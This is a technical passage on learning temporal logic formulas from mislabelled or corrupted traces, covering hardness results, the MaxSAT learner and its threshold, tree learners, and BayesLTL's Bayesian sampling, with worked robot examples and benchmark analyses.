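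*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the same divide between random and adversarial error in current theory. Many efficient learners can be modified to reach any desired accuracy when labels are wrong at random at a rate below one half, but in several adversarial models the learner's own error can't fall much below the rate of wrong labels. People who label robot runs are rarely adversaries, but a misreading they share can put wrong labels exactly where an adversary would want them.

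### Finding the best-fitting formula

A few hundred or a few thousand labels may contain enough information to identify a good formula, but a program still has to find it. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule that contradicts the fewest labels is NP-complete even for rules of the form "these propositions are all true", which have no temporal operators. An algorithm that solved every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly would give fast algorithms for all problems whose solutions are easy to check. The difficulty comes from the wrong labels, because with correct labels the learner can easily find a rule of this form by keeping every proposition that is true in all the positive examples.

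Finding a small temporal formula that fits the labels is hard even when every label is correct. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, showed that deciding whether any formula of a given size fits a sample of infinite traces is NP-complete when the formula may contain any number of two-argument operators such as "and" or "until". Fixing the number of these operators in advance makes the problem solvable in polynomial time.

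For finite traces and a logic without "not" and "until", Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) showed in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* that the learning problem is NP-complete if formulas can combine "next" with "and", "next" with "or", "eventually" with "and", or "always" with "or". Without any of these four pairs, it is solvable in polynomial time. Allowing a formula to contradict some labels cannot make the general problem easier, since a limit of zero contradictions is a special case. Finding the smallest automaton is also NP-hard.

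The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow algorithms for such problems must be. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a computer check in the proof language Lean confirmed that OpenAI's algorithm is fast enough to refute the hypothesis. The algorithm's running time is not polynomial, and it is still unknown whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026).

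Short formulas can still be found even though the problem is NP-complete. Mascle and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that tries every formula in order of size, and it could count the labels each formula contradicts as easily as check that there are none. Its running time grows linearly with the number and length of the traces but exponentially with formula size. With three kinds of step, there are at most 34 million formulas with five syntax-tree nodes and at most about 10¹⁵ with ten.

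A learner can also find an accurate rule without finding the best-fitting one. Angluin and Laird give a polynomial-time method for rules that join many short conditions with "and". The method tests each condition separately on the examples that violate it. If the condition is part of the rule, all of these examples are unacceptable, and only a share η of them will have positive labels. A much higher share means the condition does not belong. The same test would work for a specification that joins temporal constraints from a fixed list, since each constraint is either true or false on a trace.

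For some specifications, random errors seem to make an easy learning problem intractable. Suppose every trace has n steps, and a trace is acceptable if p is true at an odd number of the steps on a secret list. An automaton with about 2n states can check this, because it only has to track the current step and whether the count so far is odd or even. With correct labels, the list is easy to find. Each label gives one equation about which steps are on the list, and adding equations together eliminates unknowns until the list is known.

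Adding equations also combines their errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that a sum of k labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^k. If 10% of labels are wrong (η = 0.1), a sum of ten labels is right 55% of the time, and a sum of fifty is right barely more than 50% of the time.

The labels still contain enough information to identify the true list. If p is true at each step with probability one half, any two different lists disagree on exactly half of all traces, so no wrong list nearly matches the true one. For n = 100 and η = 0.1, the sharper bound gives about 325 labels for a 95% chance that the true list fits best. But finding the best fit by comparing every list would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ lists, or about 10³⁰.

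Blum and colleagues found a faster method, which collects far more labels than necessary so that it can cancel the unknowns with fewer additions. Its running time still grows almost exponentially, as 2 to a power on the order of n/log n. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) reports a widespread belief that no efficient algorithm exists, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still assumes it. If the belief is right, no polynomial-time method can learn every small automaton from randomly mislabelled traces, however many labels people provide.

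## The MaxSAT learner, which accepts a set share of misfits

Applying minimum disagreement means finding the formula that contradicts the fewest labels, and a MaxSAT solver can do this search. The solver takes a list of logical constraints, some compulsory and some optional, and looks for true-or-false values that satisfy all the compulsory ones and as much as possible of the rest. Gaglione and colleagues built a learner on such a solver in 2021, to their knowledge the first for temporal formulas. *MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2022) extended it to real-valued measurements. The user supplies a labelled sample and a threshold κ, and the learner returns the smallest formula whose loss is at most κ.

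### Labels as soft constraints

The MaxSAT learner extends the exact SAT learner. It uses the same Boolean variables and still tries specifications in order of increasing size, but it makes some constraints optional. The solver must satisfy every *hard* constraint, while each *soft* constraint has a weight that counts only if the solver satisfies it.

The hard constraints are the exact learner's rules for the formula's structure and meaning. They must hold even on mislabelled traces, because a solver that could break them would fill in whatever truth values match the labels.

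Each label, which the exact learner had to obey, becomes one soft constraint. In a sample of m traces each label has weight 1/m, so the weights add up to one. For each size n, starting at 1, the search then runs as follows:

1. The learner builds the hard constraints for formulas of size n and adds the labels as soft constraints.
2. The solver finds values that satisfy every hard constraint and the greatest possible weight of soft ones.
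3. If that weight is at least 1 − κ, the learner reads off the formula and stops. Otherwise it raises n by one.

The journal version's constraint for "next" has a small gap because it does not fix the value of X φ at a trace's last step, where X φ should be false. A solver could set it to true there and so satisfy a label that the formula contradicts. Roy (2024) added the missing condition in *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification*.

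### Why no smaller formula qualifies

Gaglione and colleagues prove that the search always ends, that the formula it returns has a loss of at most κ, and that no smaller formula does.

The proof matches each formula of size n to solver values that encode its structure and its truth values on each trace, and these satisfy all the hard constraints. The soft constraints they satisfy correspond to the labels the formula agrees with, so the total weight of those constraints is one minus the formula's loss. The solver maximizes this weight, so it finds a formula with the lowest loss at size n. If that loss is above κ, so is the loss of every other formula of size n, and the learner can safely move on to n + 1. The search ends because some formula, possibly a huge one, agrees with every label as long as no trace carries both labels.

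The user may also give the traces unequal weights, which must be positive and add up to one. The theorem then holds for the weighted loss, which is the total weight of the contradicted labels.

### Ten traces and one wrong label

Suppose the ground truth is G ¬water, "never water", which has size three. The only proposition is water, and the sample has ten traces of different lengths. In each trace, d stands for a dry step and w for a wet one.

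| Traces | Given label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| ddd, dddd, ddddd, dddddd | positive | positive |
| wddd | positive | negative |
| ddw, dwwd, wwd, wdwd, wddwd | negative | negative |

Someone has passed a run in which the robot started in a puddle. Each label has weight 0.1, and the best formula at each size is:

| Size | Best formula | Labels contradicted | Satisfied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
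| 1 | water | 7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | ¬water | 3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | G ¬water | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | X G ¬water | 0 | 1.0 |

With κ = 0.05 the learner needs a formula with a weight of at least 0.95, and no formula smaller than size four reaches that. It returns X G ¬water, "dry from the second step on", which an exact learner could also return. This formula lets the robot start every run in water, although it looks sensible.

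With κ = 0.1, a weight of 0.9 is enough, so the learner stops at size three and returns the ground truth. This formula contradicts only the one wrong label, so a user who checks the contradicted labels would find the mistake and could correct it.

With κ = 0.3, the learner stops at size two and returns ¬water, which means only that the robot is dry at the first step. This formula contradicts the wrong label and two correct ones, and it accepts a robot that starts dry and then wades.

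Any κ of at least 0.1 but below 0.3 gives the right answer here. This range exists because two of the rejected runs start dry, so ¬water misclassifies them. If every rejected run had started wet, ¬water would contradict only the wrong label, and the learner would return it even at κ = 0.1.

### Choosing κ

Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) describe κ in *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* as the percentage of noise to tolerate. If the share of wrong labels in the sample is at most κ, the ground truth meets the threshold, so the learner's formula can't be larger than the ground truth. This limits the formula's size but doesn't guarantee that the formula is correct.

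Setting κ equal to the error rate is risky because the share of wrong labels varies from sample to sample. If each of 100 labels has a 5% chance of being wrong, more than five are wrong in about 38% of samples, and the ground truth then disagrees with too many labels to meet a threshold of κ = 0.05. With κ = 0.09, this happens in about 3% of samples.

A higher threshold has its own cost. In a large sample with random errors, a formula with true error e has a loss of about η + e(1 − 2η). It therefore meets the threshold if

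e ≤ (κ − η) ÷ (1 − 2η)

For η = 0.05 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 5.6%. Any formula that is smaller than the ground truth and wrong about fewer than 5.6% of traces will displace it. If all the labels are correct, the limit at κ = 0.1 is 10%.

This matters most for rare but important events. Suppose every label is correct, and the household robot reaches its goal by wading in 8% of runs. The formula F goal, which doesn't mention water, has a loss of 0.08 and size two. With κ = 0.1, the learner stops there and never tries (¬water) U goal, which has size four. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the loss of F goal stays near 8%. Minimising disagreement over all formulas up to size four would select the ground truth, but the MaxSAT learner does so only within one size at a time. The user could lower κ, or give the wading runs enough extra weight to raise the loss of F goal above κ.

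If two people label the same traces, the user can estimate η from how often they disagree. If both make random errors at the same rate η, they disagree on a share d = 2η(1 − η) of traces, which gives η = (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2. For example, a disagreement rate of 18% corresponds to an error rate of 10%. The estimate leaves out errors that come from a misreading both people share.

The user can also record the lowest loss at each size and see where it stops falling quickly. In one of the journal version's tests, on a robot that pushes a ball, the best formula contradicted 33.3% of the labels at size one, 19.3% at size two and 15.7% at size three. Finding the best formula took 37 seconds at size two and 38 minutes at size three, so in practice the choice of κ also depends on how long the user can wait.

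### Opposite labels from several people

Gaglione and colleagues define a sample so that no trace can have two different labels, but their MaxSAT encoding could handle such a trace. Suppose three people each label the same ten traces, and each of the 30 labels has weight 1/30. If two people accept a trace and one rejects it, the solver gets a soft constraint of weight 2/30 for accepting the trace and another of weight 1/30 for rejecting it, and every formula satisfies exactly one of them.

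The opposing votes partly cancel. Accepting the trace gains only 1/30 more than rejecting it, whereas the difference is 3/30 when all three people agree. A disputed trace therefore has a third of the influence of an undisputed one. If only two people label a trace and they disagree, it has no influence.

The search is no longer guaranteed to end for every κ. If the labels on two of the ten traces split two to one, any formula contradicts at least two of the 30 labels, so the lowest possible loss is 0.067. With κ = 0.05, the learner would search forever. The user can avoid this by counting the minority labels first and setting κ above their share.

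*Learning Interpretable Behaviour Classifiers for PDDL Planning* (Lequen, 2024) gives each trace a single score, positive if the formula should accept the trace and negative if it should reject it. The solver maximises the total score of the accepted traces. The votes on a trace could be combined into its score beforehand, so two votes for and one against would give +1. Votes from a more reliable person could count for more, and the next section, on BayesLTL, relates such weights to error probabilities.

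### A tree of small formulas

Larger formulas take the solver too long, so Gaglione and colleagues also offer a learner that combines small formulas in a decision tree, as Neider and Gavran's second learner does. Each branching point checks traces against a temporal formula, and each leaf accepts or rejects all the traces that reach it. The tree can be written as a single formula by joining the tests along each accepting path with "and", then joining the paths with "or".

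The learner builds the tree from the top. If at most a share κ of the traces at a node have the minority label, it makes the node a leaf with the majority label. Otherwise it uses the MaxSAT search to find the smallest formula whose score reaches a minimum μ, splits the traces with that formula, and repeats this on each part. The finished tree has a loss of at most κ, because each leaf does, but it may be much larger than necessary.

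Scoring a formula by one minus its loss fails on lopsided samples. With one positive and 99 negative traces, a formula that rejects everything scores 0.99. It also sends all 100 traces down the same branch, so if κ is too small for the node to become a leaf, the learner gets the same sample again and never finishes.

The learner fixes this by giving the positive traces and the negative traces half of the total weight each. A formula that rejects every trace then has a weighted loss of 0.5. The score is the weighted loss or one minus the weighted loss, whichever is larger, because a formula that picks out the negative traces separates the two groups just as well. Any formula that scores above 0.5 sends at least one trace down each branch, so the tree can't grow forever. To find the best split, the learner runs the MaxSAT search twice, the second time with all labels reversed.

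Wrong labels do more harm in small branches, because of both the balanced score and the rule for leaves. If a branch has two positive and 18 negative labels, each positive label weighs nine times as much as each negative one, so a bad run mislabelled as positive strongly affects the choice of formula. With κ = 0.05, a branch of fewer than 20 traces can't become a leaf while it contains any minority label, so the tree keeps splitting until it has isolated the mislabelled trace, much as an exact learner adds exceptions.

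### Real-valued signals

The journal version applies both learners to *signal temporal logic*, which describes measurements such as speed or joint angle instead of true-or-false propositions. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a number, and its temporal operators have time limits. For example, G[0,60](speed < 30 ∧ angle < 60) requires a vehicle to keep its speed below 30 km/h and its steering angle below 60° for the first 60 seconds.

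Besides the operators, the solver now has to choose a cut-off for each comparison and a start and end for each temporal operator. A MaxSMT solver, which extends MaxSAT to arithmetic, can find these numbers together with the formula's structure. Labels remain soft constraints, and the minimality theorem still holds if the user allows a comparison on every measurement.

Real-valued cut-offs probably make it easier to fit a wrong label. If two signals differ in one measurement at one time, a formula with one comparison and one temporal operator can separate them, using a cut-off halfway between the two values. An exact learner could therefore describe a mislabelled signal as an exception with a fairly short formula, although it may need several such tests to separate that signal from all the others.

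In the ball-pushing test, the robot had four strategies, and the sample for each contained 150 runs of that strategy and 150 of the others. At κ = 0 the direct learner timed out, while the tree learner found formulas that classified all 300 runs correctly for each strategy. With a strict enough μ, between 0.7 and 0.9 depending on the strategy, the tree learner timed out too. A high loss does not by itself mean that the labels are bad. The researchers didn't flip any labels in this test, so the 15.7% loss at size three reflects how little a formula of that size can describe.

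### The benchmark of 148 samples

For their main experiment, Gaglione and colleagues generated 148 samples from 12 formulas based on patterns common in software verification. Each sample had 12 to 1,000 traces of up to 15 steps. They then copied each sample and randomly flipped up to 5% of the labels in the copy. Each learner had 900 seconds per sample.

| Learner | Time-outs, correct labels | Time-outs, some flipped | Average size, correct labels | Average size, some flipped |
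|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SAT | 36 | 124 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.001 | 47 | 130 | 3.47 | 4.89 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 87 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 40 | 2.59 | 2.54 |
| Exact tree, adapted to stop at κ = 0.05 | 51 | 127 | 5.92 | 9.62 |
| MaxSAT tree, κ = 0.05, μ = 0.8 | 23 | 85 | 6.77 | 7.05 |
| MaxSAT tree, κ = 0.05, μ = 0.6 | 7 | 38 | 30.91 | 56.55 |

At κ = 0.001 the MaxSAT learner is almost exact, since it can contradict only one label per 1,000 traces. It timed out more often than the SAT learner because MaxSAT problems are harder to solve. Tolerance saves time only when it lets the search stop at a smaller formula. When both learners returned formulas of the same size, their running times were similar.

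Time-outs at κ = 0.05 increased from 27 to 87, even though no sample had more than 5% of its labels flipped and the ground truth therefore always met the threshold. One likely reason is that the flipped labels used up the share of misfits the learner accepts. When the labels are correct, κ = 0.05 lets the learner settle for a simpler formula that is wrong about up to 5% of the traces. It loses that option when 5% of the labels are flipped, and has to search larger formulas. Raising κ to 0.1 restores some of the leeway, and the learner timed out on only 40 samples.

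This can't be the whole explanation. At κ = 0.001 there is almost no room for a simpler formula either, yet with correct labels the learner timed out on only 47 samples. When the solver can choose which labels to ignore, it probably also needs longer to show that no formula of a given size is good enough. There are about 75 million ways to ignore five labels out of 100.

The tree learner with μ = 0.6 had the fewest time-outs, but its formulas averaged 57 distinct subformulas on the flipped samples, far too many for most people to read. At μ = 0.8 its formulas were much shorter, but it had almost as many time-outs as the direct learner at the same κ.

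### Whether the learner found the ground truth

Gaglione and colleagues report time-outs, running times and formula sizes, but not how often the learned formula was equivalent to the one behind the sample. Roy gives the same results and doesn't measure recovery either. The experiment therefore shows that tolerance helps the learner finish, but not how often it finds the right formula.

The formula sizes suggest that the learner often returned formulas that were too simple. Of the 12 ground truth formulas, three have size 2 or 3, and the other nine have sizes from 5 to 19 as written. At κ = 0.1, the learner finished 108 of the flipped samples, and the formulas it returned had an average size of 2.54. Unless most of those samples came from the three shortest formulas, many of the returned formulas must be smaller than the ground truth.

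The evidence is clearer on the samples with correct labels, where the exact learner returns the smallest formula that agrees with every label. Any smaller formula therefore contradicts some correct labels. The average size fell from 3.76 for the exact learner to 2.59 at κ = 0.1, even though the tolerant learner finished ten more samples. At least some of that reduction is underfitting, in which a formula is too simple to capture the rule. The exact learner's formulas may already be too simple.

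A direct test would be easy to add because the ground truths are known. One could translate each learned formula and its ground truth into automata and check whether they accept the same traces. Classifying fresh, correctly labelled traces with the learned formula would show how often it disagrees with the ground truth.

Lequen tested learned formulas on fresh examples, though without deliberately wrong labels. The task was to recognise how a particular planning program behaves. In one test problem, a program makes sandwiches and carries them to children on trays. Two of the learned formulas specify, roughly, that a tray eventually returns to the kitchen. They classified all the test runs correctly but not all the training runs. The smallest training problem had as many trays as children, so no tray had to go back. An exact learner would have rejected both formulas because of this unusual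 case. Tolerance can therefore help even when every label is correct, but it can also make the learner miss a rule that matters only in rare cases.

Lequen also adds a hard constraint that the formula must accept at least one positive trace and reject at least one negative one. This constraint would rule out the formula that rejects everything, which fitted the cautious supervisor's labels best in the previous section. A formula that accepts only one positive trace would still pass.

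### When the traces themselves are wrong

A soft label lets the learner disregard a whole trace, which is wasteful if only one sensor reading in it is wrong. Fahim and colleagues instead let the learner consider corrected versions of the trace. They measure the difference between two traces of equal length by *Hamming distance*, the number of places where a proposition is true in one and false in the other. The user sets a limit k on how many readings in a trace may be wrong, and each recorded trace is replaced by the group of all traces within distance k of it.

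For two propositions and two steps, a group with k = 1 contains five traces: the recorded one and four with a single change. Groups grow quickly. With three propositions and ten steps, a group contains 31 traces at k = 1 and 31,931 at k = 4.

The learner selects traces from each group, and hard constraints require every selected trace to fit its label. Each group also has a soft constraint, which is met if at least one of its traces is selected. A group is a misfit only if no trace can be selected from it, and the share of misfit groups must be at most κ. As before, the learner searches for the smallest formula that meets this threshold.

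Taken literally, this definition is too loose. If any reading may be wrong and k is at least one, a single proposition such as "hot" fits every sample perfectly, because the learner can assume that "hot" was true at the first step of each positive trace and false at the first step of each negative trace. The user therefore has to restrict the search further, either by limiting which readings may be wrong or by listing propositions that the formula must contain. Fahim and colleagues include the second option in their method.

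They ran ten tests, each with one proposition corrupted for one to four consecutive steps. They compared their method with the MaxSAT learner and with a version of that learner that also had to use certain propositions. None of the three methods returned the ground truth in any test.

Four tests concern an air-conditioning system with the rule G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), which means whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. With κ = 0.25, the new method returned G(AC → occupied) three times. This formula means the air conditioning runs only in occupied rooms, so a system that never turns on satisfies it. It reverses the direction of the original rule and leaves out the temperature.

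The other six tests use common formula patterns, with κ between 0.14 and 0.25. Some results are close to the ground truth:

| Ground truth | MaxSAT learner | MaxSAT with required propositions | Group method |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(x₁ → G x₀) | ¬x₁ | x₁ → G x₀ | G(x₁ → x₀) |
| F x₁ → (¬x₀ U x₁) | x₁ | (x₀ → x₁) U x₁ | ¬x₀ U x₁ |
| G ¬x₀ | G x₀ | ¬x₀ | ¬x₀ |
| F x₀ | x₀ | x₀ | x₀ |
| F x₁ → (x₀ U x₁) | x₁ | x₀ U x₁ | x₀ U x₁ |

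Fahim and colleagues judge that their formulas are logically closer to the ground truth overall, and the first two rows support this. But in four of the ten tests, including the last three rows, the MaxSAT learner with required propositions returned the same formula as the group method. It took one second to find x₀ U x₁, while the group method took 30. Much of the improvement over the plain MaxSAT learner may therefore come from specifying which propositions are required.

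The high thresholds may also explain why the formulas fell short. The labels in these tests were correct before the researchers corrupted the traces, and the groups already allow for the corruption. A κ of 0.25 lets the formula contradict another quarter of the sample, so the learner could return ¬x₀ instead of G ¬x₀ if few runs begin without x₀ and meet it later. Rerunning the tests with κ near zero would show whether the groups or the threshold caused the shortfall.

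## BayesLTL, which weighs formulas by probability

The MaxSAT learner needs a threshold from the user and returns a single formula, even if many others fit the labels equally well. *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim, Muise and colleagues, 2019) introduced BayesLTL, which instead gives every candidate formula a probability and returns a set of highly probable ones. A formula becomes less probable when it contradicts a label, but its probability never falls to zero, so one wrong label cannot rule out the correct formula.

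Kim and colleagues wanted to explain how two sets of plans differ, such as the plans of two competing systems. They were concerned about noisy sensors and mistakes such as misclicks, but they tested the learner by moving traces into the wrong set, which is equivalent to flipping their labels.

### Formulas built from templates

BayesLTL doesn't search all temporal formulas. It chooses one of seven templates and fills in propositions:

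| Template | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global | G p | p is true at every step |
| Eventuality | F p | p is true at some step |
| At most once | G(p → (p W G ¬p)) | p is true during at most one unbroken stretch |
| Stability | F G p ∧ G(p → (p W G ¬p)) | p becomes true once and stays true to the end |
| Until | p U q | p is true at every step before q becomes true, and q does become true |
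| Response | G(p → X F q) | whenever p is true, q is true at some later step |
| Precedence | (q ∧ ¬p) R ¬p | p is never true unless q was true earlier |

W ("weak until") is like "until", but does not require its right-hand side to ever become true. In "φ R ψ" (φ releases ψ), ψ must stay true up to and including the first step at which φ is true, or to the end of the trace if φ is never true.

A formula can use the same template several times, joining the filled-in copies with "and". Each copy is a *conjunct*, so G dry ∧ G lit has two. A formula can't mix templates, and the templates take only plain propositions, not negated ones. The robot's rule, (¬water) U goal, can therefore be expressed only if the traces also include a proposition such as "dry" to replace ¬water.

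Even so, there are far too many formulas to try one by one. With 20 propositions, a template that takes one proposition has 20 possible conjuncts and gives 2²⁰ formulas, or about a million. One that takes two has 400 possible conjuncts and gives 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰.

### The prior and the likelihood

Bayes' rule combines what the user believed before seeing the labels with what the labels add:

P(φ | X) = P(X | φ) × P(φ) ÷ P(X)

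X is the labelled sample. P(φ) is the *prior*, the probability of formula φ before the learner receives any labels. P(X | φ) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the sample if φ is the ground truth. The *posterior*, P(φ | X), is the prior times the likelihood, divided by P(X). P(X) is the same for every formula, so the learner can ignore it when comparing formulas.

The prior in BayesLTL is the product of a weight for the template, a probability for the number of conjuncts, and the average weight of the propositions in the formula. The user can raise the weight of templates or propositions that seem more relevant.

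The number of conjuncts follows a geometric distribution with a "decay rate" of λ, which Kim and colleagues set to 0.7. They write that each added conjunct reduces the formula's probability by λ, which could mean multiplying the probability by 0.7 or by 0.3. The calculations below give both versions because the choice affects the results.

The proposition weights don't penalize longer formulas. If all propositions have equal weight, the average weight is the same for a formula with one conjunct as for one with ten. A prior that also accounted for the number of ways to choose the propositions would be stricter. With 20 propositions, there are 20 "global" formulas with one conjunct and 190 with two, so dividing the probability equally within each group would make each two-conjunct formula another 9.5 times less probable than a one-conjunct formula.

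The likelihood is a product with one factor per trace. A trace with a positive label contributes 1 − α if it satisfies the formula and α if it doesn't. A trace with a negative label contributes 1 − β if it violates the formula and β if it satisfies it. Setting α and β to zero would give an exact learner, since one label that disagrees with the formula would make the product zero. If labels flip at random with rate η, setting α = β = η gives each label its true probability.

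Two opposite labels on the same trace lower every formula's likelihood, but none falls to zero.

### Misfits weighed against conjuncts

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If all templates and all propositions have equal weight, the most probable formula is the one with the lowest value of

a × ln((1 − α)/α) + b × ln((1 − β)/β) + N × c

Here a and b are the numbers of positive and negative labels that the formula contradicts, and N is its number of conjuncts. The constant c is ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 or ln(1/0.3) = 1.20, depending on how λ enters. The most probable formula is therefore the one that minimizes disagreement with the labels plus a penalty for each conjunct.

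The MaxSAT learner sets a limit on misfits and looks for the smallest formula within it, whereas BayesLTL penalizes each misfit and each conjunct. The misfit penalty depends on the number of misfits, not their share of the sample, so doubling the sample roughly doubles the penalty for a formula that misclassifies a fixed share of traces, while the penalty for conjuncts stays the same. Larger samples therefore support longer formulas, and a rule that matters in only 8% of runs can enter the formula once there are enough labels.

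At α = β = 0.01, a misfit costs ln 99 = 4.60. At 0.25 it costs ln 3 = 1.10. Dividing by c gives the number of extra conjuncts that the most probable formula may contain to fit one more trace:

| α and β | Cost of a misfit | Extra conjuncts, factor 0.7 | Extra conjuncts, factor 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the ground truth is G dry, "the robot is always dry", and someone rejects a dry run by mistake. The robot crossed a dark room in that run but in none of the accepted runs, so the formula G dry ∧ G lit fits every label. At α = β = 0.01, this formula is 69 times as probable as the ground truth if adding a conjunct multiplies the prior probability by 0.7, and 30 times as probable if the factor is 0.3. At α = β = 0.25, these ratios fall to 2.1 and 0.9, so the ground truth is more probable only with the higher error rate and the stricter prior.

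With α = β = 0.01, BayesLTL behaves much like an exact learner whenever a few conjuncts are enough to fit a wrong label. But adding conjuncts can only make a formula stricter, so it can exclude a good run that someone wrongly rejected but cannot admit a wet run that someone wrongly accepted. To fit the wet run, the learner would have to drop G dry or change templates, which would usually contradict many other labels. BayesLTL should therefore be more robust to supervisors who are too lenient than to those who are too strict.

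### Weights from error rates

When several people label a trace, the same logarithm gives the weight each vote should have, which is ln((1 − η)/η) for someone who errs at random with rate η. The weight is 2.94 for an error rate of 5%, 1.39 for 20% and zero for 50%. One vote from a person who errs 5% of the time therefore narrowly outweighs two opposing votes from people who err 20% of the time, whose weights add up to 2.77. Adding the weights this way is valid only if people make their mistakes independently. A MaxSAT learner could use these weights for its soft constraints.

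Unequal values of α and β can also correct for the cautious supervisor, who rejects 60% of good runs. Suppose this supervisor also passes 1% of bad runs, and that 30% of runs are good, as before. The ground-truth formula then contradicts 18.7% of the labels, while the formula that rejects everything contradicts only 12.7%.

Some of these misfits are more surprising than others. If a formula accepts a run that the supervisor rejected, it implies a common mistake, and the right penalty is ln(0.99/0.6) = 0.50. If it rejects a run that the supervisor passed, it implies a rare mistake, and the right penalty is ln(0.4/0.01) = 3.69. The average penalty per trace is then 0.12 for the ground truth and 0.47 for the formula that rejects everything. Setting α = 0.024 and β = 0.38 in BayesLTL produces these penalties. Kim and colleagues allow unequal values but suggest choosing them by how important each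 set is. A user who knows the two error rates can calculate them instead.

No choice of α and β helps if the errors follow a misread rule that is also among the candidates. In the earlier sample of 1,000 robot traces, the misreading fits every label and the ground truth contradicts 100 of them. At α = β = 0.1, each contradiction makes the ground truth nine times less probable. The likelihood multiplies these factors as if the errors were independent, so the misreading comes out about 10⁹⁵ times as probable as the ground truth.

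### How the sampler moves

BayesLTL explores the formulas with the *Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, which wanders from one formula to the next so that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Each iteration has two parts, a proposal and a decision:

1. With probability 0.2, the sampler proposes a fresh formula from the prior, choosing a template, a number of conjuncts and the propositions. These restarts are the only way to change templates.
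2. Otherwise it makes a small change to the current formula. Half the time it proposes adding a conjunct, chosen at random from those not yet in the formula. The other half, it proposes removing one of the existing conjuncts at random.
3. It calculates how probable the proposed formula is relative to the current one, and corrects this ratio for how often it proposes the move and its reverse.
4. If the corrected ratio is at least one, it accepts the proposal. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio, and stays where it is if it doesn't.

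The occasional step to a less probable formula keeps the sampler from getting stuck on the first decent one.

For example, suppose there are 20 propositions and the current formula is G dry. An addition picks "lit" with probability 1/19, while a removal from G dry ∧ G lit picks "lit" with probability 1/2. Without a correction, the sampler would undo this step far more often than it made it, and would visit short formulas too often. Multiplying the ratio for the addition by (1/2) ÷ (1/19) = 9.5 cancels this bias, if we ignore the small effect of restarts.

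The correction can give formulas padded with irrelevant conjuncts more combined probability than the unpadded formula. Kim and colleagues give the example of adding "the earth is round" to a formula about holding blocks, and note that the posterior favours the shorter version. This holds for any single pair of formulas, but there may be many padded versions. If ten irrelevant propositions are true throughout every trace, a "global" formula has 1,024 versions that fit equally well. The unpadded version is the most probable, but it has only 1/1.7¹⁰, or 0.5%, of their combined probability if each added conjunct multiplies a formula's probability by 0.7 (7% if the factor is 0.3).

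BayesLTL chooses its output by counting how often its sampler visits each formula. The experiments used 2,000 iterations and discarded the first 300, so a formula with 0.5% of the probability would get about eight visits, too few to distinguish it reliably from its padded versions. A simple improvement would be to rank the visited formulas by prior times likelihood, which the sampler already calculates.

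### Results on planning problems

Kim and colleagues tested BayesLTL on six standard planning domains, including stacking blocks, moving goods and scheduling satellites. For each domain they took three problems with vocabularies of different sizes, from 11 to 55 propositions, and drew 20 ground truths per problem from the seven templates. A planner then generated 20 traces that satisfied each ground truth and 20 that violated it. This gave 360 samples, each with 40 correctly labelled traces. They set α = β = 0.01.

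BayesLTL's formulas classified 94% to 100% of the traces correctly, averaged over the 20 samples for each problem. A run took 1.2 to 4.7 seconds. Scoring 2,000 formulas drawn at random took about as long and reached 83% to 99% accuracy, but found fewer good formulas. It found at most 3.7 per sample on average, compared with as many as 114.5 for BayesLTL.

Neider and Gavran's exact learner timed out on 202 of the 360 samples, with a limit of five minutes each. The comparison favours BayesLTL because every ground-truth formula came from BayesLTL's templates, while the exact learner had to search all of LTL.

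The researchers then swapped traces between the positive and negative sets and measured how accurately the resulting formulas classified the same traces under their original labels. Average accuracy stayed above 90% with 25% of the traces swapped (ten out of 40), but fell sharply once the rate passed 40%. The exact learner returned no formula at any rate of 10% or more. The swaps cannot explain all of these failures, because it had already timed out on more than half of the clean samples.

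When α and β are equal, of two formulas with the same number of conjuncts, the one with fewer misfits always ranks higher. The value of α and β affects only the trade-off between misfits and conjuncts. This probably explains why a learner with α = β = 0.01 can cope with an error rate of 25%, and why the results changed little when Kim and colleagues varied the settings.

The setting of α and β does matter to anyone acting on the probabilities, a use discussed in the next section. At α = β = 0.01, a rival formula that fits one more label than the ground truth by luck becomes 99 times as probable as the ground truth. At the true error rate of 0.25, it should be only three times as probable, so a sampler with the lower setting would assign near certainty to the rival on weak evidence.

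### What a good fit says about the truth

BayesLTL can reach an accuracy above 90% without finding the ground truth. A formula that misclassifies four of the 40 traces scores 90% on the original labels. It fits the swapped labels at least as well as the ground truth does if at least two of those four traces had their labels swapped, which happens 26% of the time when ten labels are swapped at random. A formula that misclassifies 20 traces fits as well only 0.02% of the time. Swapping a quarter of the labels therefore seldom leads to a bad classifier, but it can easily lead to a slightly wrong formula instead of the right one.

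The results were quite ambiguous even when the labels were correct. The average number of perfect or near-perfect formulas per sample ranged from 3.1 in a block-stacking problem with 16 propositions to 114.5 in a purchasing problem with 36. Kim and colleagues report that the set almost always included the ground truth, which is stronger evidence of recovery than the MaxSAT experiments offer. But someone picking at random from a set of 115 formulas would have less than a 1% chance of choosing the right one. They don't report how often the set still included the ground truth after the swaps.

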